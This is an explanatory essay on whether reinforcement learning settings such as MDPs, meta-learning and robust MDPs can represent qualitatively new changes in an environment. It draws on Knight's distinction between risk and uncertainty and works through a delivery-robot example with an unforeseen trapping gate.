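# Whether Formal Learning Settings Can Represent Qualitatively New Change in the Environment

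## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. An agent usually goes through training, in which an algorithm adjusts its behaviour as it practises, often in a simulator, and then deployment, in which it does its actual job. Conditions in deployment rarely match those in training, because roads, warehouses, customers and other machines keep changing after training ends. Researchers have devised several formal settings, or mathematical statements of the problem the agent has to solve, that allow for some difference between the two stages. In meta-learning, the agent trains on many related tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. Robust reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that still works when the environment is worse than expected. Stochastic games include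 other decision-makers in the environment, and in continual learning the agent keeps learning as its data shift.

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, doubt that this list adds up to progress on the hardest part of the problem. They write that the growing number of settings gives the impression that machine learning is on its way to solving its deepest issues, provided researchers make enough progress on each subproblem and then combine the results. They think it possible that little of this research addresses the core difficulty that the past is in general no straightforward guide to the future, because nearly every extension of the field's standard model still requires a researcher to anticipate and quantify important properties of a future that may differ in kind from anything seen so far. They call this approach anticipate-and-train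 and contrast it with biological evolution, in which many different solutions persist and later events eliminate those that fail.

The complaint has a harsher and a milder form. In the harsher form, the formalisms rule out the unknown future by axiom. In the milder form, which appears in the introduction, Lehman and colleagues accept that extensions such as meta-learning answer the criticism in theory but argue that they fail to do so in practice. The difference matters to anyone choosing a setting, because mathematics could settle the harsher form, while the milder one depends on what people actually write into the mathematics.

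### A delivery robot and its model

A robot carries parcels from its dock to an office at the other end of a building. Each time, it can take the short corridor, which earns 10 if the corridor is clear and −10 if it is blocked. It can take the long corridor, which always earns 4. Or it can stay at its dock and earn 0. It has to choose before it can see whether the short corridor is clear.

The usual model for such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes sequential choice using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The robot's states are "at the dock" and the various ways a trip can end. Its actions are short, long and stay. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for each state and action, and "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. The only interesting transition probability here is *p*,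 the probability that the short corridor is obstructed. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state or history. "Always take the long corridor" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between the corridors".

The standard objective is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the average reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The short corridor's expected reward is 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 10 − 20*p*, and the long corridor's is 4. The best policy therefore takes the short corridor when *p* is below 0.3 and the long one when *p* is above 0.3. Staying at the dock is never best, because its expected reward is always 4 less than the long corridor's.

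In problems with many steps, the goal is to maximise the expected value of a discounted sum of rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Each of the robot's trips is a single decision, so the example doesn't need discounting.

An MDP describes one environment, and the calculation above assumes that the robot will work in that environment. Lehman and colleagues point out that most formal treatments of reinforcement learning do not distinguish between the training and deployment environments. Other settings define success over more than one environment. The *environment family* is the set, distribution or class of environments over which a setting defines success. A plain MDP's family has one member. An obvious way to enlarge the robot's family is to include every value of *p* from 0 to 1.

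Within that family, a move from *p* = 0.1 to *p* = 0.4 is a *quantitative change*, meaning a change in the value of something the family already lets vary. Such a change can still be important, as when this one reverses the best choice of corridor.

Now suppose the building's owner installs a gate in the long corridor, and it traps any robot that enters. A trip that ends with the robot trapped scores −50. A technician then frees the robot, and the next trip starts from the dock as usual. The family has no "trapped" state and no way for the long corridor to lead to one, so no value of *p* describes the new building. This is a *qualitative change*, meaning that describing it requires a state, action, mechanism or kind of actor that the environment family lacks.

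| Obstruction probability *p* | Short corridor | Long corridor, before and after the gate | Dock | Best before the gate | Best after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 4, then −50 | 0 | short | short |
| 0.4 | 2 | 4, then −50 | 0 | long | short |
| 0.7 | −4 | 4, then −50 | 0 | long | dock |

The gate harms only a robot that had moved to the long corridor for safety, not one that was already using the short corridor. Once *p* passes 0.5, the best remaining choice is to stay at the dock, which was pointless at every *p* in the original model. This fits a warning from Lehman and colleagues that optimising hard against anticipated risks can leave an agent more exposed to other risks. The result depends heavily on where the gate is placed, though. Had the owner put it in the short corridor, the same caution would have saved the robot. The example shows that such a failure is possible,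 but not how common it is.

Whether a change is qualitative depends, by definition, on the family as well as on the event. If the designer had written that the long corridor's reward lies anywhere between −50 and 4, the gate would have been a quantitative change like any other. Lehman and colleagues draw the line with an example, a new type of actor in the world, which they think researchers wrongly hope to cover by adding numerical noise to the old dynamics. Leaving out the wider range may look careless, but a designer who writes −50 beside the long corridor has already thought of a disaster there, even if she has not thought of a gate. Representing the change therefore depends on her foresight, as Lehman and colleagues say, and the statement "this setting handles change" has no definite meaning until someone says what is in the family.

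Training a policy well does not ensure that it will cope with the gate. Most modern agents are neural networks, which return an action for any input, whether or not that action is sensible. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by cap size and thickness. If it meets an unfamiliar species whose features fall among those of the known kinds, the network will still classify it. It would probably be wiser to leave the mushroom alone, but nothing in the training rewarded leaving unfamiliar things alone. The robot is worse off than this agent because its view from the dock is the same the day after the gate is installed as the day before.

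### What Knight meant by uncertainty

The word "Knightian" in Lehman and colleagues' title refers to the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He needed this distinction to explain profit. In theory, competition lowers the price of a good to its cost, leaving no profit, yet real firms regularly make profits and losses. Knight argued that measurable risk could not explain these profits and losses because it does not prevent perfect planning. A firm that knows the odds of a fire can insure against it and count the premium as a cost.

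According to Knight, an uncertainty is measurable when there are similar cases to count. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* he sorts probability judgments on this basis. We can calculate the chance of a six from the make of a fair die. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a house fire that way, but can get a usable figure from records of other houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because his decision is so nearly unique that there is no body of similar cases to tabulate, so he has only what Knight calls an estimate. Knight saw these three kinds of judgment as regions on a continuous scale.

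The robot's *p* could fall at different points on this scale. If the maker has logged a thousand trips and found the short corridor obstructed on 200, then 0.2 is a statistical probability. If the building opened yesterday and she sets *p* at 0.2 on instinct, it is an estimate. She can use either number in the MDP.

Knight believed that people facing uncertainty still use probabilities. He insists that the manufacturer estimates the outcome and is likely also to estimate the chance that he is right. He even says that the difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty does not affect conduct when only a single case is at stake. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, concluded that economists had misread him. They argued that he accepted that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities, and that by "uncertainty" he meant situations in which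 insurance markets collapse because the insured grow careless or mainly bad risks sign up. The economist John Kay, in *Radical uncertainty* (2020), regards this as rewriting history. Knight's text partly supports both readings. He calls it meaningless to speak of calculating the manufacturer's probability of error, but insists that the manufacturer still judges it.

Knight gives only one sentence to events that nobody has thought of. To complete his list of the elements of uncertainty that affect conduct, he adds occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. Lehman and colleagues name events of this kind after Knight, and they base that usage on his general distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty.

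### Two present uses of "Knightian"

Some writers use "Knightian uncertainty" to mean that the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. Cass Sunstein defines it this way in *‘We simply do not know’* and borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. One could press a political scientist for a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the figure. Both possible outcomes, democracy and dictatorship, are clear. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) likewise uses the term to mean that the distributions of outcomes are unknown, a condition also called ambiguity.

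Machine learning has adopted this usage. An experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) offers an agent two levers, each of which pays 1 or nothing. At every step, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets each lever's chance of a payout, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The agent chooses the second lever because its worst case is better, 0.4 against 0.3. It will not switch even if the first lever keeps paying better, since past payouts are no guide to the next one. This is a severe kind of ignorance, but the levers, payouts and ranges are all known from the start, and no lever is added or breaks during the experiment.

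Lehman and colleagues use "Knightian uncertainty" differently, to mean outcomes that nobody has listed, which they call unknown unknowns. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2017), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and the risk/uncertainty distinction*, complain that economists of most schools neglect possibilities that people never imagine and write instead about those that people can at least state. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) uses the term for new events that appear unexpectedly and have no statistical relation to what came before. The corresponding state of mind is *unawareness*, which means not having a possibility in mind at all, as opposed to thinking it unlikely. Formal models of unawareness include the MDP with growing awareness in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025).

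The robot's maker may know only that *p* lies somewhere in a range, in which case the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. A gate that the maker has never thought of is an outcome nobody has listed. An agent can handle the range well and still fail at the gate, so calling it "robust to Knightian uncertainty" leaves open which kind of uncertainty it can handle.

### Friedman's objection

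Milton Friedman thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty invalid. In a passage that Kay quotes, he wrote that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". An argument about betting, which Frank Ramsey put forward and later theorists elaborated, supports this view. In this argument, the price someone would pay for a ticket that returns 1 if the short corridor is obstructed is her probability that it is obstructed, whether or not she has any statistics. If she pays 0.6 for that ticket and 0.6 for a ticket that returns 1 if the corridor is clear, she spends 1.2. Exactly one ticket pays, so she is certain to lose 0.2. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and she can rule it out by having prices that obey the laws of probability.

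Kay, speaking also for his co-author Mervyn King, answers that rational people do not bet on most things, but say "I don't know" and walk away. This is a fair description of people, but it helps an artificial agent less. The robot cannot decline to choose, because staying at the dock is one of its three actions and has a value like the others. If it takes the long corridor, an onlooker can always describe it as having assumed that *p* is at least 0.3. Friedman's "as if" is therefore hard to refute with Kay's answer when the outcomes are known and only the probabilities are missing, at least for a single choice, and Knight had conceded about as much.

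Lehman and colleagues object that Friedman's assumption in effect blames the agent for failing to anticipate everything an open world might produce, however much computation that would take. They add that in machine learning, the blame falls on the experimenter who designed the training environment. They ask how a caveman without the concept of a computer could estimate the year in which someone invents the graphics processor. They quote Kay and King on the same point: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel."

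This seems right, and the betting argument shows why. Somebody has to describe an event before anyone can price a bet on it. The argument constrains the probabilities on a given list of events, but has no bearing on where the list comes from. Friedman's word "conceivable" already contains this restriction.

Writing on Econlib (2008), Bryan Caplan challenged believers in unlisted outcomes by asking what probability corresponds to not knowing that you don't know. If the answer is zero, he argued, people who see the event happen ought to conclude that they are delusional, and they don't. The robot's model suggests an answer, because its transition table has no row for "trapped", which is different from having a row with a zero in it. Caplan is right that the two look alike before the event. Both add nothing to the expected reward, so the robot takes the same corridor in either case. They differ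 afterwards because updating by Bayes' rule can never raise a zero, whereas a missing row is repaired by adding it, which is not an update of probabilities.

The designer could set aside some probability for "something else". A forum post, *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, recommends roughly this for human forecasters. Someone asked two centuries ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science of 2023 could not have thought of computer science, but could have reserved some probability for sciences that did not yet exist. One commenter would rather call this model error, and others doubt that it deserves special treatment. The post also concedes that reserving this probability often changes no decision, since possibilities that people cannot conceptualise can hardly guide what they do. Similarly, assigning five per cent to "something else" does not help the robot decide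 which corridor to avoid.

Lehman and colleagues are more hopeful on this point. They say some policies are less fragile than others under surprises that nobody has named, and their example is an aircraft that carries more fuel than its route requires. Spare fuel helps with many problems, but these include ones that airlines know well, such as headwinds and closed runways, so the example is weaker evidence about wholly unforeseen events than it first appears. It is unclear how far general caution can replace a list of possible surprises, and the answer may well differ between settings.

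Whichever view of probability is right, someone has to write the list of possibilities. Someone choosing a setting for an agent that will face change can therefore ask the same questions about each candidate. The answers for the plain MDP are the baseline that other settings should improve on.

1. What must the designer write down beforehand? For the plain MDP, she writes the robot's three actions, the ways a trip can end, the rewards and a single value of *p*.
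2. What does the best policy then do? It compares *p* with 0.3 and takes the same corridor on every trip.
3. What happens when the gate appears? If that corridor is the long one, the robot loses 50 on its next trip and on each trip after that, because nothing in the setting gives the policy a reason to change.

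## How meta-learning represents change

Meta-learning gives the delivery robot a reason to change corridor when its trips turn out badly, which the plain MDP did not. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) illustrates the idea with a robot chef. Every customer's kitchen has its own layout and appliances, and learning each one from scratch would be slow and possibly dangerous. The maker therefore has the chef practise in a range of kitchens until it is good at finding its way around an unfamiliar one.

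### The objective and its best policy

In meta-learning, each environment is a task, and each task is an MDP. The designer supplies a *task distribution*, the probability distribution that produces both the training tasks and the test tasks. In each round of training, the computer picks a task from this distribution and the agent works in it for *H* episodes, an episode being one run from start to finish. Training adjusts the agent's parameters θ to increase

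J(θ) = E[G₍K+1₎ + G₍K+2₎ + … + G₍H₎],

where G₍i₎ is the discounted reward from episode *i* and the average runs over tasks as well as over luck within a task. The first *K* episodes are free practice, and their rewards do not count. The robot gets no free practice, so its *K* is 0.

Learning is worthwhile because the sum covers the agent's whole time in a task. A poor first episode can still raise J if the information it yields improves the later ones.

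The agent does not know which task it is in, but it can have a *belief*, a probability for each task given everything it has seen. Joining the belief to the ordinary state produces a new MDP, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits to Duff and Barto. In this MDP, the reward for an action is its average reward over the tasks, weighted by the belief. Each step moves the agent and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. An optimal policy for this MDP is called Bayes-optimal because it best balances learning about the task with using what it already knows. Beck and colleagues show that when *K* is 0, this problem is exactly the meta-learning objective. The best meta-learned agent therefore identifies its task as far as doing so increases its expected reward, and acts on a solution suited to that task.

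### Two kinds of day

Suppose the robot makes ten trips a day. Half of all days are quiet, and on those days the probability *p* that the short corridor is obstructed is 0.1. The other half are busy, and on those days *p* is 0.8. Each day stays quiet or busy throughout, but nobody tells the robot which it is. Each day is a task, and each trip is an episode.

With the same payoffs as before, the short corridor averages 8 per trip on a quiet day and −6 on a busy one. Always taking the long corridor earns 40 a day, and always taking the short one earns 10.

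The robot can do better by trying the short corridor once and then committing to whichever corridor looks better. That first trip earns 1 on average. The corridor is clear with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a quiet day is then 0.45/0.55 = 0.818 if the corridor was clear and 0.05/0.45 = 0.111 if it was obstructed.

| First trip | Chance | Probability of a quiet day | Short corridor, per later trip | Long corridor, per later trip | Best total for nine later trips |
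|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.55 | 0.818 | 5.45 | 4 | 49.1 (short) |
| Obstructed | 0.45 | 0.111 | −4.44 | 4 | 36 (long) |

The day's expected total is 1 + 0.55 × 49.1 + 0.45 × 36 = 44.2, which beats 40.

Committing after one trip is not yet Bayes-optimal, because it ignores what later trips reveal. A robot that keeps using the short corridor until its first obstruction earns 46.8. The optimal policy, found by working backwards from the tenth trip, earns about 50.2 and sometimes returns to the short corridor after an obstruction. After one clear trip and one obstruction, the probability of a quiet day is 0.36 and the short corridor's expected reward is about −1, but the optimal policy tries it again because eight trips remain and the chance of discovering a quiet day is worth the likely loss. A robot that knew the kind of day every morning would earn 60, nearly 10 more than the best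 policy without that knowledge.

These figures depend on the designer's proportions. If nine days in ten are in fact busy, trying once and committing earns only 18.4, while always taking the long corridor still earns 40. The difference, 21.6, is the first policy's *regret*, which is the reward it loses relative to a stated comparison policy. Here the comparison is the best policy for the true proportions. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (2022) uses regret to measure how well a policy computed from a limited sample of tasks carries over to unseen ones. The robot can therefore lose a lot of reward even in a world that contains only the two kinds of day it trained on.

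### How a network learns to identify its task

Exact planning with beliefs is impractical for all but the simplest problems. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) instead trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward that followed and a signal for whether the episode has ended. The hidden state persists from episode to episode within a task and resets when a new task begins.

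Learning takes place at two speeds. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward from whole tasks. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts quickly to a new task only through its hidden state. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the objective implicitly requires exploration, without anyone programming it in, because a network that must do well over several episodes benefits from learning about the task early.

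Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown chances of paying out. With 5 levers and 10 pulls, RL² averaged 6.7 payouts, against 5.0 for random choice and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed method derived from the Bayes-optimal solution. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, RL² averaged 438.9 payouts, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the training algorithm, not from a limit on what the network could represent.

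Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with exact solutions on ten prediction tasks and four two-lever bandits. The two behaved almost identically. The researchers could also translate the networks' internal states into those of the Bayes-optimal agents, and back, with little loss in most cases. On simple tasks, then, the mathematical optimum is a good description of what training produces.

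### The gate belongs to no task

Now the owner installs the gate, and every trip down the long corridor brings a penalty of 50. In the task distribution, the long corridor gives a reward of 4 on both kinds of day, and neither kind has a gate.

If the robot meets an obstruction on its first trip, it concludes that the day is probably busy and enters the long corridor, as it learned to do. Under the rule of trying once and committing, it enters the gate on all nine remaining trips and loses 450. Averaged over both outcomes of the first trip, the day's total is 1 + 27 − 202.5 = −174.5. A robot that never adapted and always took the short corridor would earn 10.

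Bayes' rule does not help the Bayes-optimal robot decide whether to turn back after the first −50, because that outcome has zero probability on both kinds of day and the update divides zero by zero. A trained network will still produce some action, and might turn back through lucky generalisation, but it was never trained on such a history. Beck and colleagues observe that an agent needs to identify only those differences between tasks that occur in the distribution and change the best policy. The long corridor's reward never varied in training, so tracking it would not have improved the network's policy.

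If the designer had put the gate into one per cent of the training days, a single −50 would identify a gate day, and the best policy after an obstructed short corridor and a trap would be to stay at the dock. The agent would lose 50 at the gate instead of 450. Meta-learning can produce an agent that changes its behaviour after only one accident, but only if the designer includes that kind of accident in the task distribution.

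She is also likely to leave it out, because of how researchers usually build these distributions. A task distribution can in principle contain any set of tasks, but Beck and colleagues report that the tasks commonly share their states and actions and differ only in rewards, transitions and starting states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) similarly defines varying environments as ones that share states and actions but differ in transitions and rewards. If the set of states is fixed, a new state such as "trapped" cannot be added.

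Caution might be trained separately. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) contrasts Bayes-optimal agents, which act in a new situation as if the uncertainty were known, with people, who often behave differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. In basic decision experiments, its modified meta-training produced agents with some of this sensitivity to missing knowledge. Such caution would help where an agent can recognise unfamiliarity before it acts. The robot cannot see the gate from the dock, so its caution could start only after the first trap.

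### Whether the optimum involves learning how to learn

Lehman and colleagues argue that the meta-learning objective does not reward a general ability to master new tasks, although researchers often describe meta-learning as "learning how to learn". They describe what they call a caricature of the optimal agent, in a setup similar to that of Duan and colleagues. The agent trains repeatedly on tasks that cover all the important skills. At test time, it takes the actions that best reveal which task it faces, then carries out a solution it already knows. In practice these steps overlap, but none of them requires a general ability to learn. The world remains closed because the researcher has replaced a fixed distribution of situations with a fixed distribution of tasks.

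The two-day robot fits this description perfectly. All it ever learns on the job is what kind of day it is.

The argument is less convincing when the distribution is very large. If *p* could take any value from 0 to 1, the robot could not store a separate solution for each value and would have to estimate *p* from the obstructions it met. One can still call this identifying a task, but the robot would be using a general procedure that works for values of *p* it had never met. The argument also concerns the optimal agent, while a deployed agent is a network whose training stopped short of the optimum. Defenders of meta-learning can therefore reply that sufficiently broad training produces learning that goes beyond the training distribution, even if the objective doesn't require it.

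Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, give this reply its clearest support. They studied in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in a prompt without any change to the model's weights. Lehman and colleagues consider it a form of meta-learning that emerges without anyone designing for it. Each task in the experiment was a hidden list of eight weights, and each example paired eight inputs with a target, which was their weighted sum plus noise. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, saw up to 16 examples and had to predict the targets.

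The researchers varied *M*, the number of different weight lists in training. The best strategy for the training tasks alone is to remember all *M* lists and average them, giving more influence to those that fit the examples better. This is close to the optimal agent that Lehman and colleagues describe. The best strategy for any list the researchers might draw is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights directly from the examples.

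With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if it were remembering lists and did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved less this way and did much better on new lists. A sharper change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, further training on the same tasks moved the transformer towards remembering them, while above it, further training moved it towards ridge regression. Larger networks needed more varied tasks to cross the threshold.

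This is good evidence against inferring a network's abilities from the optimum of its training objective. The transformer did well on new tasks because it did not fully minimise its training error. Raventós and colleagues call these tasks "fundamentally new", which seems too strong. Each was a new set of values for the same eight weights, drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training lists, so by the definitions used here the change was quantitative. A robot trained on thousands of values of *p* might similarly learn to count obstructions and cope with any value of *p*, but it could not learn anything about the gate from its count.

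### Larger worlds and unseen tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) described a much richer test in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The team trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task combines a layout, a goal, sometimes other players, and a set of "production rules". A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with other objects when the two come close together. The game can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment to find out which combinations are useful and which are dead ends.

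AdA used the same basic method as RL², with a transformer for its memory. During training it had one to six attempts at each task, and an automatic curriculum selected tasks at the edge of its abilities. When tested on tasks held out from training, some of them written by hand, it adapted within minutes, a timescale comparable to that of trained players in a human study.

AdA discovers rules it has not met before by running its own experiments, so it is not just looking up a stored answer. But all of these rules are written in a language of conditions and object replacements that the designers created. The held-out tasks use the same language, and a mechanism that the language cannot express is as absent from AdA's training as the gate is from the robot's. The experiment shows how far an agent can generalise from the tasks it practised to the rest of a huge environment family, but it is much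 weaker evidence about changes outside that family.

Experiments that deliberately separate training tasks from test tasks address that question more directly. Duan and colleagues trained RL² in 5 × 5 mazes and tested it in 9 × 9 mazes, allowing four times as long for each attempt. Their best network found the target on its first attempt in 97.1 per cent of the large mazes, compared with 99.3 per cent of the small ones. Its use of memory declined more, with the second attempt at least as short as the first in 91.7 per cent of small mazes but only 71.4 per cent of large ones.

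In more recent work, called in-context reinforcement learning, agents improve as their record of a task grows, while their weights stay fixed. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) tests a simulated running animal with target speeds between 0.1 and 3.0, and a simulated ant that must walk in a given direction. The agents trained on the lower part of each range and were tested on the upper part. The new method consistently outperformed the methods it was compared with, which the paper attributes to a learned model of the world that captures structure common to all the tasks, such as the laws of motion. If so, the method's success should not extend to tasks that lack this structure. These tests involve only quantitative change, since a faster run obeys the same mechanics as a slower one.

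*Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a more demanding criticism, that such tests use tasks too similar to the training set. Its agent trained on six types of task in Minigrid, a collection of small grid puzzles with features such as locked doors and lava, and was tested on four new types. Performance curves averaged over 20 unseen tasks or levels showed generalisation, and the method adapted faster and received more reward than similar ones. A new type of task is a bigger change than a higher speed, but puzzles from one collection share a grid, a set of moves and a stock of objects, so a new type can be a new arrangement of familiar parts. The method could also outperform similar ones and still fail many of the new tasks.

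Even an agent that adapts successfully can incur large penalties along the way. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that these agents generalise remarkably well to unfamiliar tasks, but that researchers have overlooked whether they do so safely. An agent that learns from its own record has to have an accident before the record can include one. The robot, for example, incurs a penalty of 50 for every piece of evidence it gets about the gate.

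Broad training can enable an agent to handle tasks well beyond those it practised, sometimes including arrangements that its designers never considered individually. But none of the experiments introduces a mechanism from outside the system that generated the training tasks. The results therefore do not refute the central claim by Lehman and colleagues, though they do show that "executes a known solution" is a poor description of the best agents.

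### Choosing meta-learning, and spotting a narrow task distribution

Meta-learning suits an agent that will repeatedly meet the same kinds of variation and must adjust quickly each time. Beck and colleagues note that training needs far more data than ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the resulting agent may generalise less well outside its task distribution. The extra training is worthwhile when a maker can train the chef once, in simulation or under supervision, and then sell it to thousands of kitchens.

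Each task must also last long enough for the agent to use what it finds out. With the two kinds of day above, a robot that makes three trips a day should always take the long corridor. If it makes four trips, trying the short corridor first is slightly better.

The choice of method matters if unfamiliar tasks are likely. Methods like RL² rely on a trained network for all adaptation, and Beck and colleagues doubt that a chef trained this way could learn to use a stove if its training kitchens had none. Other methods keep a conventional learning rule, which continues to adjust the policy by trial and error on the new task. With enough data, a chef using one of these methods could learn to use the stove, though it might touch the hot surface several times first. Similarly, the robot would run into the gate repeatedly before its policy changed.

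A task distribution may be too narrow if the agent can identify every task from its first few steps, which Beck and colleagues say is typical when tasks differ only in a few parameters. It may also be too narrow if it contains few tasks. One version of Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, has 45 distinct tasks, but reliable adaptation to unseen ones may require tens of thousands. A direct check, based on the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, is to train for longer on the same tasks and see whether performance on new ones gets worse. If it does, the agent is probably memorising.

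Another useful comparison is with an agent that learns the new task from scratch. Beck and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to search for a goal along a semicircle. If the goals move to a larger semicircle, its search strategy is no longer ideal but may still save time. If they move to the opposite semicircle, the strategy may make it slower than an agent that starts from scratch.

Once the agent is deployed, the clearest warning is an outcome that no training task could have produced. The designer can program the robot to stop and call for help whenever the long corridor gives a reward other than 4, even if the designer never imagined a gate. This alarm cannot prevent the first loss of 50, but in the example it prevents the further loss of 400.

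## How robust reinforcement learning represents change

Robust reinforcement learning tries to limit losses beforehand, whereas an alarm triggered by the robot's first unexpected loss comes too late to prevent it. The designer specifies a set of environments, and training looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across that set. She does not have to say how likely each environment is, but the meta-learning robot depended on her estimate of how many days are busy.

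The standard model is the robust MDP. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces it back to 1973, though research became active only in the mid-2000s. Two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, belong to that period. An ordinary MDP has one table of transition probabilities, P. A robust MDP has an *uncertainty set* 𝒫 of such tables, all with the same states and actions. If R(π, P) is the expected discounted reward of policy π when the true table is P, the objective is

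max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ].

For each policy, the inner part finds the table under which that policy earns least. The outer part then picks the policy whose worst-case return is highest. Researchers often describe this as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an adversary, sometimes called nature, responds with the table in the set that is worst for that policy.

The usual way to build the set, as Grand-Clément describes it, is to estimate the probabilities from past records and include every table within some distance of the estimate, with a larger distance where there are fewer records. If a set built this way contains the true table 95 per cent of the time, the policy has at least a 95 per cent chance of earning its calculated worst case or more.

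### What a wider interval buys

The short corridor's expected reward, 10 − 20*p*, falls as the obstruction probability *p* rises, so its worst case is always at the top of the interval for *p*. If the maker is sure that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.25, the worst case is 5, which beats the long corridor's 4, so the robot takes the short one. If she raises the top of the interval to 0.35, the worst case drops to 3 and the robot takes the long one. If *p* is actually 0.1, the short corridor's expected reward is 8, so the robot loses an average of 4 per trip by taking the long one.

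The same trade-off appears with the two kinds of day, on which *p* is either 0.1 or 0.8. A robust robot given these two values takes the long corridor all day, because any attempt at the short one would lower its total on a busy day. It earns 40 a day no matter how common busy days are. When half the days are busy, the best meta-learned policy earns about 50.

Now the owner installs the gate in the long corridor. The table shows what the robot chooses under five uncertainty sets, and what it then earns per trip if *p* is really 0.2.

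| Uncertainty set | Worst case, short | Worst case, long | Dock | Choice | Actual reward once the gate is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* from 0.1 to 0.25 | 5 | 4 | 0 | short | 6 |
| *p* from 0.1 to 0.35 | 3 | 4 | 0 | long | −50 |
| *p* from 0 to 1 | −10 | 4 | 0 | long | −50 |
| *p* from 0.1 to 0.35, long corridor from −50 to 4 | 3 | −50 | 0 | short | 6 |
| Either corridor anywhere from −50 to 10 | −50 | −50 | 0 | dock | 0 |

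Widening the interval for *p* as far as possible protects the robot fully against obstruction but not at all against the gate. It even does harm here, because it sends the robot into the corridor where the gate is. Like the plain MDP's policy, the robust policy never changes, so the robot loses 500 over each day's ten trips.

In the fourth row, the maker has allowed for a disaster in the long corridor, and the robot avoids the gate without a single accident. The meta-learned robot had to lose 50 once before it could recognise a gate day. Protection before the first accident is the main advantage of worst-case methods, but here the robot has it only if the maker suspects the right corridor.

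If she suspects both equally, as in the last row, the robot stays at its dock forever, safe but delivering nothing. It does so only because she assumed that waiting there is harmless. If she also allows that waiting might carry a penalty of 50, perhaps because someone could trip over the robot, all three actions have the same worst case and the criterion ranks them equally.

### The condition that makes the problem solvable

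A robot that makes a sequence of decisions needs a method for working out the worst case over whole journeys. The usual tool for an ordinary MDP is the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of being in one state through the values of the states that may follow. The robust version is

v(s) = max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

Here v(s) is the reward the agent can guarantee from state s. The agent picks a probability π(a | s) for each action, and the adversary picks the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state. The square bracket contains the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Without the minimum over P, this would be the ordinary Bellman equation.

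To solve it, a computer starts with any guess for v, puts it into the right-hand side and uses the result as its next guess. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ or less. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the error below 1 per cent of its initial size. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that a single round can still require too much computation in practice, because each round includes a worst-case search.

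Grand-Clément shows that the equation has exactly one solution for a very broad class of sets. That solution is the value of the best policy only under further conditions, the most important being *rectangularity*. A set is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state independently of those for other states. A stricter version, (s,a)-rectangularity, also requires independence across actions. Either condition makes it possible to do the calculation one state at a time.

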